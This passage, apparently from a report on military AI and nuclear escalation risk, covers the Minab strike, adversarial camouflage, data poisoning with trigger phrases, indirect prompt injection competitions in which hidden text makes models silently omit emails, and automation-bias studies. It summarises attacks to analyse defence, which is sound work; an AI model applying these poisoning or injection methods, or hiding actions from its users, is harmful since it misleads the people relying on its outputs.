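This is strong evidence that old data was the main cause. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) cites former military officials who told him in March that the base would have been a "deliberate" target, chosen long in advance from a list that Central Command had built over decades. AI mostly helped to find unknown or moving targets. He argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake, since a closer comparison of satellite images or a simple internet search could have revealed the school.

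Later reporting makes it harder to rule out AI as a contributing cause. In September Bloomberg reported on an unreleased internal Pentagon review. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, writes that officials involved in the review told Bloomberg that flawed intelligence, outdated imagery, staff cuts and overreliance on AI had all contributed to the strike. The article's headline therefore overstates its evidence, since the officials described AI as one cause among several. EconoTimes, citing Bloomberg, reports that Maven had recommended the school site as a target.

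These accounts fit together if Maven drew on the old target list and recommended a site that people had wrongly classified years before. Nobody has published evidence that a model invented a military use for the building. Planners working without AI could have used the same list and made the same mistake, as their predecessors did with the embassy in Belgrade. The strongest criticism of AI is that it helped the military strike faster than its staff could check the targets. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports a similar view from former officials, who say that the systems largely worked as programmed but that the people using them may have been unable to keep up.

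It is unclear how much checking took place. Albergotti's sources say that reviewers would have checked the targets in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike, and could have asked for a computer comparison of old and new images if something seemed odd. They had little reason to ask, because their information was outdated. US doctrine also provides for target vetting, which tests the intelligence behind a target, but makes it optional. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but the newspaper could not establish whether Central Command had done it. Shanahan, who once led Project Maven, saw no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence.

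The military had also lost some of the people who might have caught the error. Air Force Times, citing Politico, reports that Secretary Hegseth cut the Pentagon's centre for protecting civilians by about 90 percent in February, and reduced Central Command's civilian casualty team from ten people to one. It is uncertain whether a larger team would have reviewed this building.

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, acknowledged that his forces had used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to help pick targets and insisted that humans had approved the strike. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he too believed a human had made the final decision. They are probably right, but human approval offered little protection while the database still listed the school as a military site.

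The United States has responded partly with more AI. Keating, citing Bloomberg, writes that Palantir upgraded Maven to review the underlying intelligence again before it makes a recommendation. The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026) reports that Central Command also tightened its targeting procedures and now uses AI more widely to verify intelligence, although the military has not formally accepted responsibility for the strike. Some targeting experts suggest automatically checking targets against public services such as Google Maps, which would have had a good chance of flagging the Minab school. The value of the Maven upgrade depends on which sources the system now uses, because reviewing the same outdated database again would have had almost no chance of flagging the school. No published test shows how many errors the new checks catch.

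### Why officials caught one error and missed the other

The report on the Chinese ship contained a single alarming claim about a major power, and acting on it required planes and a boarding party. Officials therefore had a reason and some time to ask what evidence supported the claim. At Minab, the military needed to notice that one entry among a thousand targets was out of date, and nothing about the entry looked unusual. The analyst had caught the error in 2019, but the note stayed in the wrong computer system.

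Even in the ship case, the check came very late. Someone could have questioned the chatbot's answer before the report circulated, when correcting a mistake would have taken an analyst only a few minutes. CNN found no single standard for verifying AI-generated information across the military and the intelligence agencies. According to The Maritime Executive, CNN's sources also said that comparable errors had happened before, but didn't say how many. Outsiders can't tell whether officials catch most such errors or only the most spectacular ones.

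In a nuclear crisis, a report that a rival was preparing to launch would probably get at least as much scrutiny as the report on the ship, if there were time. Routine records would get much less. If China had moved nuclear missiles to a base that an American database still listed as conventional, US planners could put the base on a long target list for a conventional war. Officers could then approve the strike without knowing that it would hit part of China's nuclear deterrent.

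## How an adversary can mislead military AI

Nobody is known to have deliberately caused the errors behind the Minab strike or the report on the Chinese ship. In a war, an opponent also tries to cause errors, so ordinary test results are less informative. Suppose a program correctly labels 99 military trucks out of 100 and fails only on trucks under a certain kind of netting. An opponent who discovers this can put the netting on every truck. Garcia (2026), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, warns that a system that performs well in controlled tests may behave unpredictably once an adversary manipulates its inputs.

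### Decoys and altered appearance

A good dummy vehicle can fool image-recognition software, just as dummies fooled human observers long before AI. Before the 1944 Normandy landings, the Allies set up inflatable tanks in England to suggest an attack elsewhere. To fool the software, a dummy's builder needs to know only what the real vehicle looks like from above. When this works, the software confidently identifies the dummy as a real vehicle, and a person looking at the same picture may well agree.

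Software also has weaknesses that people don't share. A neural network turns an image into a score for each label. Someone with a copy of the network can calculate which changes to the image would most reduce the score for "vehicle", and print a pattern based on the result. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) describes several generations of vehicle camouflage built this way and points out their importance for militaries. The program fails to mark the vehicle and gives no sign of an attack, so an analyst who looks only at marked objects will miss the vehicle. The same analyst would probably notice a brightly patterned sheet on a car roof when looking at the whole picture.

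Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, tested such patterns on real cars. They had full access to the detector, an older model called YOLOv3. When they digitally pasted a pattern onto car roofs, the detector's accuracy score fell from 56 percent to 6 percent. They attribute the drop mainly to the pattern's design, but a random pattern on the roof already cut the score to 20 percent. They then printed the patterns, placed them on or around three cars, and filmed from about 40 metres up and from a drone at 60 metres. The detector's confidence fell to between 20 and 75 percent of its usual level, depending on the car, the light and the placement. Strips laid around the car reduced confidence most in the digital test, but outdoors they reduced it less than roof patterns did. For the outdoor films, Woo and Lee report only the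 loss of confidence, not how many cars the detector missed.

A second experiment was less successful for the attacker. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) designed decals using only colours their printer could reproduce and stuck them on two toy vehicles. They photographed each vehicle with and without a decal, at distances equivalent to a drone's altitude. In the 21 pairs of photographs within the range they had simulated, the decal never caused the detector to miss a vehicle. With so few pairs, the true success rate could still be as high as 13 percent, so the result is consistent with the 12 percent their simulations had predicted. They warn against applying the result to full-size vehicles outdoors.

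Their simulations also help explain why the attack is difficult. Against a program that outlines vehicles, a decal seen from almost directly overhead succeeded 69 percent of the time at 19 to 30 metres, but only 4 percent of the time at 50 to 63 metres, because distance blurs the fine detail. A pixel in a sharp commercial satellite image covers roughly 30 centimetres of ground, so a two-metre decal would be about seven pixels wide, which makes a small printed pattern a poor way to hide a missile launcher from a satellite. The attacker also rarely knows exactly what picture a drone will take. When Shrestha and colleagues fitted a printable pattern to one known image, it erased 26 percent of the vehicle's pixels outside the decal, compared with 3 percent for a pattern that had to work on every vehicle.

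Camouflage that covers a whole vehicle or uniform is a more plausible threat, and some researchers are now trying to make it look natural. *VFACamou* (2026) notes that people easily spot earlier patterns, and proposes clothing textures meant to deceive both detectors and people watching drone footage. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) blends vehicles into their surroundings and reports success against detectors that were not used to design the camouflage. If this also works against military software, an attacker would not need a copy of the software to fool it.

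### False signals and forged media

Here the attacker needs access only to a channel that the other side monitors. Ships, for example, broadcast their own positions by radio, and public tracking websites mostly publish those positions without verifying them. In June 2021 these sites showed a British destroyer and a Dutch frigate approaching Russia's naval base at Sevastopol, while live webcams showed both ships in port in Odesa. The false tracks looked like real ones, so a person could detect them only by checking another source. A program could do the same only if its designers had given it another source to check. Companies such as MizarVision, which combine public tracking data with satellite images, would have to make such checks routinely.

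Generative AI has made photographs, voices, videos and documents easy to forge. A forger needs to know what an intelligence agency collects and what its analysts would find plausible, but not how its software works. A language model could then accurately summarize a false source. If the forger plants the same story in twenty places, the summary may present it as twenty separate reports that agree.

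People often fail to notice forgeries too, even crude ones. In December 2016, a fake news article claimed that Israel's defence minister had threatened Pakistan with nuclear attack. The article named the wrong person as Israel's minister, but Pakistan's defence minister still responded on Twitter with a reminder that Pakistan was a nuclear power as well. The incident went no further, partly because he had posted a public reply rather than given a military order.

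### Corrupted training and reference data

An attacker can also tamper with a model before anyone uses it. Developers train language models largely on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. In data poisoning, an attacker plants material there, or in a more restricted collection, so that the trained model misbehaves when its input contains a particular word or phrase, called a trigger.

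Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of documents an attacker needs to poison a model barely changes with the model's size. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would be an enormous amount for a large model. They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and hid 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the data. A hundred documents were not enough, but with 250, models of every size tested produced gibberish after a trigger phrase and normal text otherwise. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016 percent of the training text.

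Any analyst would notice gibberish, so this attack could disable a tool but not plant a false report. Souly and colleagues also tested a subtler attack, poisoning the later training of an existing model so that the trigger made it comply with harmful requests it normally refused. *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (2025) demonstrates a poisoned model that misclassifies security alerts, which is much closer to suppressing a military warning. The verdict would look normal to a reader, and tests that didn't include the trigger would not reveal the problem.

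The attacker still faces obstacles. The planted text has to get past the developer's filters, and the trigger has to reach the model at the right moment, perhaps inside a document the military is likely to collect. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the effect in one of Souly and colleagues' experiments. It is also unknown whether 250 documents would be enough for today's leading models, which have many more than 13 billion parameters.

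An adversary can change the reference data that a finished system looks up without knowing anything about the model. This usually requires access to a protected database, through hacking or an insider, although false public records could also enter it. Even a system working correctly would then report the false entry. At Minab, an outdated entry went uncorrected through several reviews over the years, so staff could easily miss a planted one for just as long.

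### Instructions hidden in documents

A language model receives its user's request and the documents it reads as one stream of text. Developers train it to treat the request as an instruction and the documents as information, but it does not do so reliably. An attacker can exploit this by hiding instructions in an email, web page or file, a technique called indirect prompt injection. The attacker needs to get the model to read the document, and knowing the model's task helps.

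*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a public competition in which 464 participants attacked 13 leading models for prize money. They made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5 percent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the model did something harmful and its answer to the user contained no hint of it. In one scenario, a user asked for a summary of urgent emails, and hidden text made the model mark an important message as read and leave it out. An intelligence officer who received such a summary would have no reason to suspect the omission without opening the original messages.

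Dziemian and colleagues regard their rates as an upper bound for this kind of single-step attack, because participants could see the preceding conversation and knew which action they had to cause. Participants could also keep trying and watch the results, which is much harder against a classified network. But a determined state can make many attempts too. If each attempt had an independent 0.5 percent chance of success, a hundred would have about a 39 percent chance of producing at least one success. Attackers could also practise outside the network, because some attacks work across scenarios and models. One family of nearly identical texts worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models, and attacks that had beaten the most resistant model succeeded 44 to 81 percent of the time against the others. The Pentagon uses versions of commercial models, which foreign intelligence services can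 study for as long as they like.

Newer models resist prompt injection better, though results depend on the test. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, no attack on Claude Opus 5 worked in 129 scenarios in which it operated a web browser. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2 percent of the time, compared with 5.5 percent against the earlier Opus 4.8. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that hidden instructions succeeded 3.77 percent of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own tests, while attacks typed directly by a user succeeded only about 0.05 percent of the time. Intelligence agencies are especially exposed to hidden instructions because they collect documents written by adversaries.

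### When a crisis looks unlike the training data

Military AI can also fail in a crisis without any attacker. One cause is distribution shift, when the data a model receives in use differ from its training data. Both experiments with printed patterns include examples. On images without any pattern, the accuracy of Woo and Lee's detector fell from 56 to 34 percent when they added simulated weather and lighting changes. The program that outlines vehicles in Shrestha and colleagues' study was accurate enough for their purposes on 1,800 of 2,534 simulated images, but on only 5 of 24 photographs of toy vehicles without decals. The same change can affect programs very differently, though. Another program, which draws boxes around vehicles, found the toys in 23 of the 24 photographs.

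A nuclear crisis would change the data a military model receives. In peacetime, a country may send a few missile launchers out on familiar roads for exercises. In a crisis, it might send out most of them in one night, stop using its normal radio links and close its airspace. A model trained on peacetime patterns would have no good basis for judging whether the country was preparing to attack or taking precautions.

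Developers can't collect more examples, because there have been so few nuclear crises. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, describe this shortage as a common concern. The shortage also makes testing difficult. No nuclear alert since 1945 has ended in a nuclear attack, so a program that labelled every alert "not an attack" would have a perfect record. Developers could not use past cases to distinguish it from a program that would recognise a real attack. They can simulate crises with as many attacks as they like, but the simulated enemy will behave as its designers expect.

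### How deception could lead to escalation

A third party might try to provoke a war between two nuclear rivals, and something like this has been tried. In November 2008, during the terrorist attacks in Mumbai, a man posing as India's foreign minister telephoned Pakistan's president and threatened war. Pakistan reportedly put its air force on high alert. The caller needed no AI, but today he could clone the minister's voice, and accomplices could spread forged videos of Indian troops on the move. If Pakistan's analysts then used AI to search for confirmation, it might return the forged videos as evidence. Faking an army's movement across several independent sensors is still much harder than faking a phone call, so the deception would work best when both armies were already moving.

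A state trying only to protect itself could also alarm its rival and cause inadvertent escalation, even if its deception worked as intended. Suppose China feared that American AI could find its mobile missiles. It might move them more often, cover them, deploy decoys and send out false signals. American software might then lose track of some real launchers and count some decoys as real. Analysts in Washington could interpret more launchers on the road and more concealment as preparations for a strike. If the United States raised its own alert level in response, China would have more reason to hide its forces.

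Suspicion of tampering is also dangerous. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese scholar cited by Su and colleagues, warns that during an emergency officials could doubt the conclusions of opaque AI in facilities such as nuclear control systems. Such doubt could prevent a war if the AI gave a false warning, but it could also lead officials to dismiss a true warning or true evidence that the other side was standing down. A government that concluded an enemy had corrupted its intelligence systems might also take this for the first step of an attack. Distribution shift makes this worse, because strange outputs in a crisis could come from sabotage or from unfamiliar data, and officials may not have time to find out which.

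No publicly known nuclear alert has started with an attack on an AI system, so these scenarios are based on reasoning and on older kinds of deception.

### Does AI make deception more dangerous?

Deception is as old as war, and the hoax call of 2008 shows that a simple trick can affect a nuclear-armed state's forces. AI can add to the danger even if, as sceptics can argue, it can also expose deception. Two human analysts may disagree about a suspicious photograph, but a trick that works on one copy of a model will often work on every other copy. An army that relies on one model in many offices could make the same mistake in all of them at once.

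AI can help to catch deception. Software can compare a new image with thousands of old ones, or check whether a vehicle that looks like a missile launcher also has the right heat and radar signatures. Woo and Lee suggest looking for odd patterns on vehicles and for detections that flicker from one video frame to the next, but they did not test either defence. SIPRI recommends training operators to cross-check information from several sources and systems, which is useful if the sources are really independent and someone has time to compare them. Cross-checking helps least with judging intentions, because a launcher that moves out for protection may look the same on every sensor as one that moves out to fire.

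Sometimes the best check is to ask the other government. After a caller posing as India's foreign minister made a threat in 2008, Condoleezza Rice, then the US secretary of state, contacted the real minister, who denied having made any threat.

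## Why people accept wrong advice from machines

A false report can escalate a crisis only if someone acts on it. The analyst who passed on a chatbot's false claim about a Chinese ship had the raw intelligence at hand and could have checked the claim against it. Psychologists studied such lapses long before chatbots existed. They call them automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence or to miss what the machine did not flag.

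*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of error. A person makes an error of commission by following a machine's wrong advice, and an error of omission by doing nothing because the machine raised no alarm. The paper's example of omission is the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016. The driver was watching a film and had ignored several alerts to keep hands on the wheel. The software failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky, and the car hit the trailer.

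Analysts make an error of commission when they repeat a program's wrong label. They can also make an error of omission, which they may never discover, by missing a launcher that the program left unmarked.

### Why the machine seems trustworthy

According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review of research in aviation, medicine and the military attributes automation bias largely to how people divide their limited attention. Someone with several jobs to do stops watching the one that the machine seems to be handling. This is sensible while the machine is right, and it is most tempting when staff are busiest.

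People are more likely to accept wrong advice from a machine that is usually right. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more of these errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Improving a model can therefore make its remaining errors harder to catch. A reputation for reliability can have the same effect. When a faulty accounting system showed money missing from British post offices, the Post Office believed that hundreds of branch managers were stealing rather than that the software was wrong, and 736 managers were wrongfully prosecuted.

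Language models can give fluent explanations for their advice, unlike software that only draws a box on a satellite image. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* notes that such explanations make the advice more credible. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research on office work in which fluent AI help left people feeling that they understood a subject well when they had learned the least.

Accountability also seems to affect how strong automation bias is (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). In a long chain of staff, an analyst may assume that the developer tested the software, while the commander assumes that the analyst checked its output. A Washington Post investigation of Israeli intelligence, republished by the NZ Herald, describes a similar problem. Senior commanders received reports that did not show whether a finding came from an algorithm or a person, and one former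 official doubted that even the people writing the reports knew.

### Experiments with aircraft and doctors

The largest experiment on automation bias in a military setting used members of the public. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, to decide whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. Participants learned three features to look for and practised on five pictures. They then judged ten more, with seven or ten seconds for each and parts of the aircraft hidden. After most answers they received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their minds. Horowitz and Kahn chose at random whether the advice was right, and whether to describe its source as extensively tested or as still in testing.

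Participants changed their answers 23 percent of the time. After AI advice, those who knew least about AI changed their answers in about 20 percent of cases, compared with 25 percent for those with some knowledge and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. The drop among the most knowledgeable is less certain because few participants knew much about AI. Only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions about it correctly.

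Changing an answer could be the right choice, since the advice was often right. Participants also had good reason to take advice, because they correctly identified an average of 2.65 out of five aircraft in the practice pictures, barely better than tossing a coin. People who got every practice picture right changed their answers after AI advice 18 percent of the time, compared with more than 25 percent for those who got none right.

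Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were about the same age and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful look at the picture was enough to check the advice, cadets who received wrong AI advice switched to it about 8 percent of the time. The rate for the public was about 18 percent. (The paper's headline figures, 3.9 and 9.0 percent, are lower because they also count the rounds in which the advice was right.)

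This is encouraging, but it does not prove that military training caused the difference. The cadets were volunteers and were much better at recognising the aircraft in practice (77 percent correct against 52 percent). The gap remained when Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI, though other differences could still explain it. The cadets also risked nothing by being wrong, and the design could not measure errors of omission.

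Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin call their results the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. The imaginary AI in their study gave only a verdict, "friendly" or "enemy", without the reasons a chatbot would give. For language models, the nearest evidence comes from medicine. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports both effects in a study of 46 physicians. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites research by Umerenkov and colleagues in which written explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a proposed diagnosis, even though a fair number of the explanations contained errors. A doctor reading a plausible diagnosis is in much the same position as an intelligence officer reading a plausible account of an enemy's intentions, although the doctor can order another test and officers may behave differently.

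### When people reject good advice

People also reject correct advice from machines, a tendency researchers call algorithm aversion. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin report that in the aircraft experiment, cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of the easier rounds and the public did so in 45.1 percent, far more often than either group followed wrong advice.

These figures are probably much too high. The 236 cadets each played five easier rounds and received AI advice in about 44 percent of them, or roughly 520 rounds in total. The analysis covers 516 rounds, nearly all the rounds with advice, so it seems to include those in which the AI's advice matched a cadet's correct answer. Cadets who kept their answer in those rounds were not rejecting advice. Some aversion surely remains, but the experiment does not show that it is more common than automation bias.

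Better evidence comes from medicine, in a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues that *AI Consilium* describes. GPT-4 diagnosed cases well on its own, yet doctors who could consult it did not do significantly better than doctors with conventional resources. Many of the doctors who had GPT-4 presumably overlooked or overruled good answers. *Trusting the Tool* adds that false alarms often cause people to stop using an aid. Distrust can also be correct, as when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov disbelieved a computer's report of American missiles in 1983.

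### The Vincennes and the Patriot batteries

On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser fighting Iranian boats in the Strait of Hormuz, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 about four minutes after the airliner appeared on radar, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed that the aircraft was climbing, but the crew reported a descending fighter.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin treat this as algorithm aversion, in which the crew overruled a machine that was right. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, gives reasons to doubt such a simple explanation. Official investigators blamed stress and "scenario fulfillment", in which a crew that expects an attack unconsciously fits the evidence to it. Later studies put more weight on information overload and awkward displays. The screen did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to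 compare successive altitude readings themselves during a battle. In the 1970s, an engineer with combat experience had argued unsuccessfully for an indicator that would show this.

One reconstruction suggests that the crew may even have trusted the computer too much. Aegis may have given the airliner a new track number, the label operators use to call up an aircraft, and reassigned the old one to a US Navy plane landing on a carrier. Anyone who looked up the old number would then have seen accurate data for the Navy plane, which was descending, instead of data for the airliner.

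The US Army's Patriot air-defence system is the standard example of people trusting a machine too much. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Patriot missile shot down a British Tornado and killed both crew. Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired at the battery. About a week after that, a Patriot missile killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18.

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita explain that Aegis and Patriot can do very similar things automatically, but the Navy and the Army used them differently. The Navy expected several sailors to assess each contact and taught them that the equipment could fail. The Army told Patriot crews to fight in automatic mode by default and trained them with rote drills. In some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was only in semi-automatic mode, so a person confirmed the shot. Breaking Defense reports that John Hawley, an Army psychologist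 who worked on Patriot for 35 years, concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

The crews also had to pick out a few missiles among thousands of aircraft flights. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, the first 30 days of the war brought nine ballistic missile attacks that Patriot might have been expected to counter, and 41,000 aircraft flights. If, hypothetically, the system had mistaken one flight in a thousand for a missile, crews would have seen about 41 false missiles and nine real ones.

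People still disagree about how much blame the operators deserve. Ding mostly blames the system's development. Exercises had already exposed faults in the equipment for distinguishing friendly aircraft from hostile ones, but neither the Army nor the contractor, Raytheon, properly fixed them. Two Patriot radars following the same aircraft could also create false missile tracks, which contributed to the loss of the F/A-18. The Army later began studying its operators' vigilance and eventually warned against blaming them too much.

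The development faults seem to explain why the screens were wrong, and the training explains why so few people questioned them. But the crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide, according to the British inquiry. With so little time, even sceptical operators might have fired.

### Lavender and the 20-second check

Israel's Lavender system has prompted the most serious recent allegations of this kind. Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, who said that the system rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. At its peak, it marked 37,000 people as suspected militants. According to the officers, about two weeks into the war, staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that 90 percent belonged to Hamas. The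 army then allowed officers to adopt the lists without looking at the underlying intelligence. One source described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure that it was a man.

The real error rate may at times have exceeded 10 percent. A senior officer told Abraham that on days when targets ran short, the army attacked people with lower scores. A looser definition of a Hamas operative also included police officers and civil defence workers. A single sample taken early in the war is weak evidence of the error rate among names the army added later by lowering its standards.

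The Israeli military rejected this account. It told the Guardian that it has no AI system that identifies militants or predicts who is one. It described the system in question as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must examine every target independently.

The Washington Post's investigation supports parts of both accounts. Three people confirmed to the newspaper that Lavender scores individuals, which is hard to reconcile with calling it simply a database. The Post also reported that vetting took from three minutes to five hours, much longer than 20 seconds. But a soldier said that in some cases poorly trained troops attacked people without corroborating Lavender's predictions. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, citing the same investigation, judge that the reports of reviews lasting only seconds were "likely incorrect". This seems too strong given the soldier's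 testimony and the 20-second review described in The National's *Data-driven deaths* (2025). RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that outsiders can't fully test any of these claims without access to the military's systems.

If Abraham's sources are right, automation bias is only part of the explanation. They say commanders measured the error rate and decided to accept it, and officers then followed orders. But one officer also gave a psychological reason for his trust. "The machine did it coldly," he said. "And that made it easier." He preferred a statistical system to a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

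### Counting the errors people act on

Whether the cause is psychology or policy, the number of errors that people act on depends on the same three quantities:

errors acted on = outputs × error rate × share of errors accepted

A more accurate system can lead people to act on more errors, as an example with invented numbers shows. One system suggests 50 targets a day and is wrong about 10 percent of them. Its users accept 20 percent of those errors, so they act on one a day. A newer system suggests 1,000 targets a day and is wrong about only 2 percent. Its users have less time and trust it more, so they accept 90 percent of the errors and act on 18 a day.

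The faster system leads to mistaken action on 1.8 percent of its suggestions instead of 2 percent, so a military that was going to strike 1,000 targets anyway might make fewer mistakes with AI. In a confrontation between nuclear powers, however, the total number of mistakes matters more than the rate, because one attack on the wrong site could alarm the other side.

Real values for all three quantities are rare, but *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports them from a randomised trial in which pathologists diagnosed lung samples with an AI's help. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted diagnoses, or 2.3 percent, and in 12 of those the trial recorded harm from a pathologist adopting the wrong answer. That is an acceptance rate of about 10 percent, close to the cadets' 8 percent. AI help improved diagnoses more often than it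 made them worse. An officer reading a summary of forty reports would probably accept more errors, because the pathologists and cadets had the evidence in front of them, a tissue image or a picture of an aircraft, whereas the officer has only the summary.

The formula leaves out errors of omission. Counting them would require knowing how many real launchers the software missed and how many of these a person would have found without it.

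### Remedies and their measured effects

Training is the most popular remedy. The best military evidence for it is the difference between the cadets (8 percent) and the public (18 percent), but the cadets weren't randomly assigned to West Point, so something other than training may explain the difference. General education about AI might even increase deference if it stops early, since people with some knowledge of AI deferred most in Horowitz and Kahn's survey.

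Telling users how far to trust a system can work too. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of cases when they were told the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6 percent when they were told it was still in testing. For comparable members of the public, the figures were 11.7 and 11.4 percent, so a warning label may help only people who have learned what testing means. Users who trust a source less will also reject some of its good advice, and the adviser described as still in testing was right just as often as the other.

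Explanations of an AI's advice have often failed to stop people accepting it when it is wrong. *AI Consilium* describes a randomised study in which Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians systematically biased AI advice, which made their diagnoses less accurate. When the advice came with visual explanations, accuracy was still about nine percentage points below its normal level. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations do help when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the problem from scratch. They should therefore help more when an AI labels a photograph than when it judges whether a government is bluffing.

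Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation is more promising, and *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which it reduced over-reliance. Participants in both aircraft experiments gave their own answer before receiving any advice, so the 8 and 18 percent acceptance rates come from people who had this protection. An analyst using Maven usually sees the software's yellow boxes first, and may well accept more of its errors.

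Independent judgement takes time, however, and militaries adopt these systems largely to save time. In another trial by Goh and colleagues, doctors who used GPT-4 managed patients better but took longer. Rules that slow people down are also easy to drop in an emergency. Israel once required two pieces of intelligence from human sources to confirm a prediction by Lavender. Two people told the Post that the military reduced the requirement to one at the start of the Gaza war, and another said that staff then sometimes "cut all the work".

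## Missile warning, false alarms and the time to decide

Independent checks take time, and leaders have the least time when they are told that nuclear missiles are on the way. AI cannot extend the missiles' flight time, which sets the deadline, but it could change how long officers need to assess an alarm, how often alarms are false, and how readily leaders believe them.

### How the minutes run out

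A missile fired from Russia would reach the United States in about 30 minutes, according to the Congressional Research Service, and one fired from a submarine near the coast might take half as long. Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command quoted by the Service, estimated that the military would need a minute or so to process the president's order to fire back and two minutes to launch the missiles from their silos. A president who wanted to launch those missiles before the first warheads landed would therefore have to decide at least three minutes before impact. Missiles on submarines take longer to fire, 15 minutes by Blair's estimate and 12 according to NTI, an American group that works to reduce nuclear risks, but launching them is less urgent because the submarines would probably survive the attack.

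The table below shows how the minutes might pass if officers waited for radar to confirm a satellite warning. The radar time for a missile from Russia comes from the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), which says that the northern warning radars of the 1960s gave about 15 minutes' notice. For a submarine-launched missile, the table assumes five minutes, because Hart and Goldwater's Senate report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), says only that radar should detect it "within minutes". The table allows six minutes for the officers' assessment, roughly the time it took to dismiss a false alarm in 1979.

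| Step | Missile from Russia (minutes after launch) | Missile from a nearby submarine (minutes after launch) |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect the exhaust | First few | First few |
| Radar confirms the missile | 15 | 5 |
| Officers finish their assessment | 21 | 11 |
| Emergency call, briefing and decision | 21 to 27 | 11 to 12 |
| Last moment to order a launch from the silos | 27 | 12 |
| Impact | 30 | 15 |

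On these assumptions, the president would have six minutes for the call, the briefing and the decision in the first case, and one minute in the second. For an attack from Russia, analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service expect the president to have less than ten minutes, while Jeffrey Lewis of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies puts the time at two or three minutes at best. Officers could give the president more time by starting their assessment before the radar reports came in, but they would then have weaker evidence.

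According to the Congressional Research Service, defenders of the present system say a president can wait for better information and advisers would be unlikely to mistake an ambiguous warning for an all-out attack. Critics reply that a president without the option to launch so quickly would necessarily have time to wait.

The time to decide varies by country. SIPRI notes that Russia and the United States keep forces ready to launch within minutes, while France has no launch-on-warning policy, and China and India typically store their warheads apart from their missiles in peacetime. A false alarm in France, China or India would therefore be less likely to lead to an immediate launch. But India and Pakistan are neighbours, so a missile fired from one at the other would have a much shorter flight, and either country might fit warheads to its missiles early in a crisis.

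### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's computers showed a massive Soviet attack, with more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. In an explanation written for President Carter, Defense Secretary Harold Brown said that an attack scenario from a test had appeared on the live warning display, and that the system had automatically sent it to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain (relayed in Odom, 1979, *NORAD False Alarm*).

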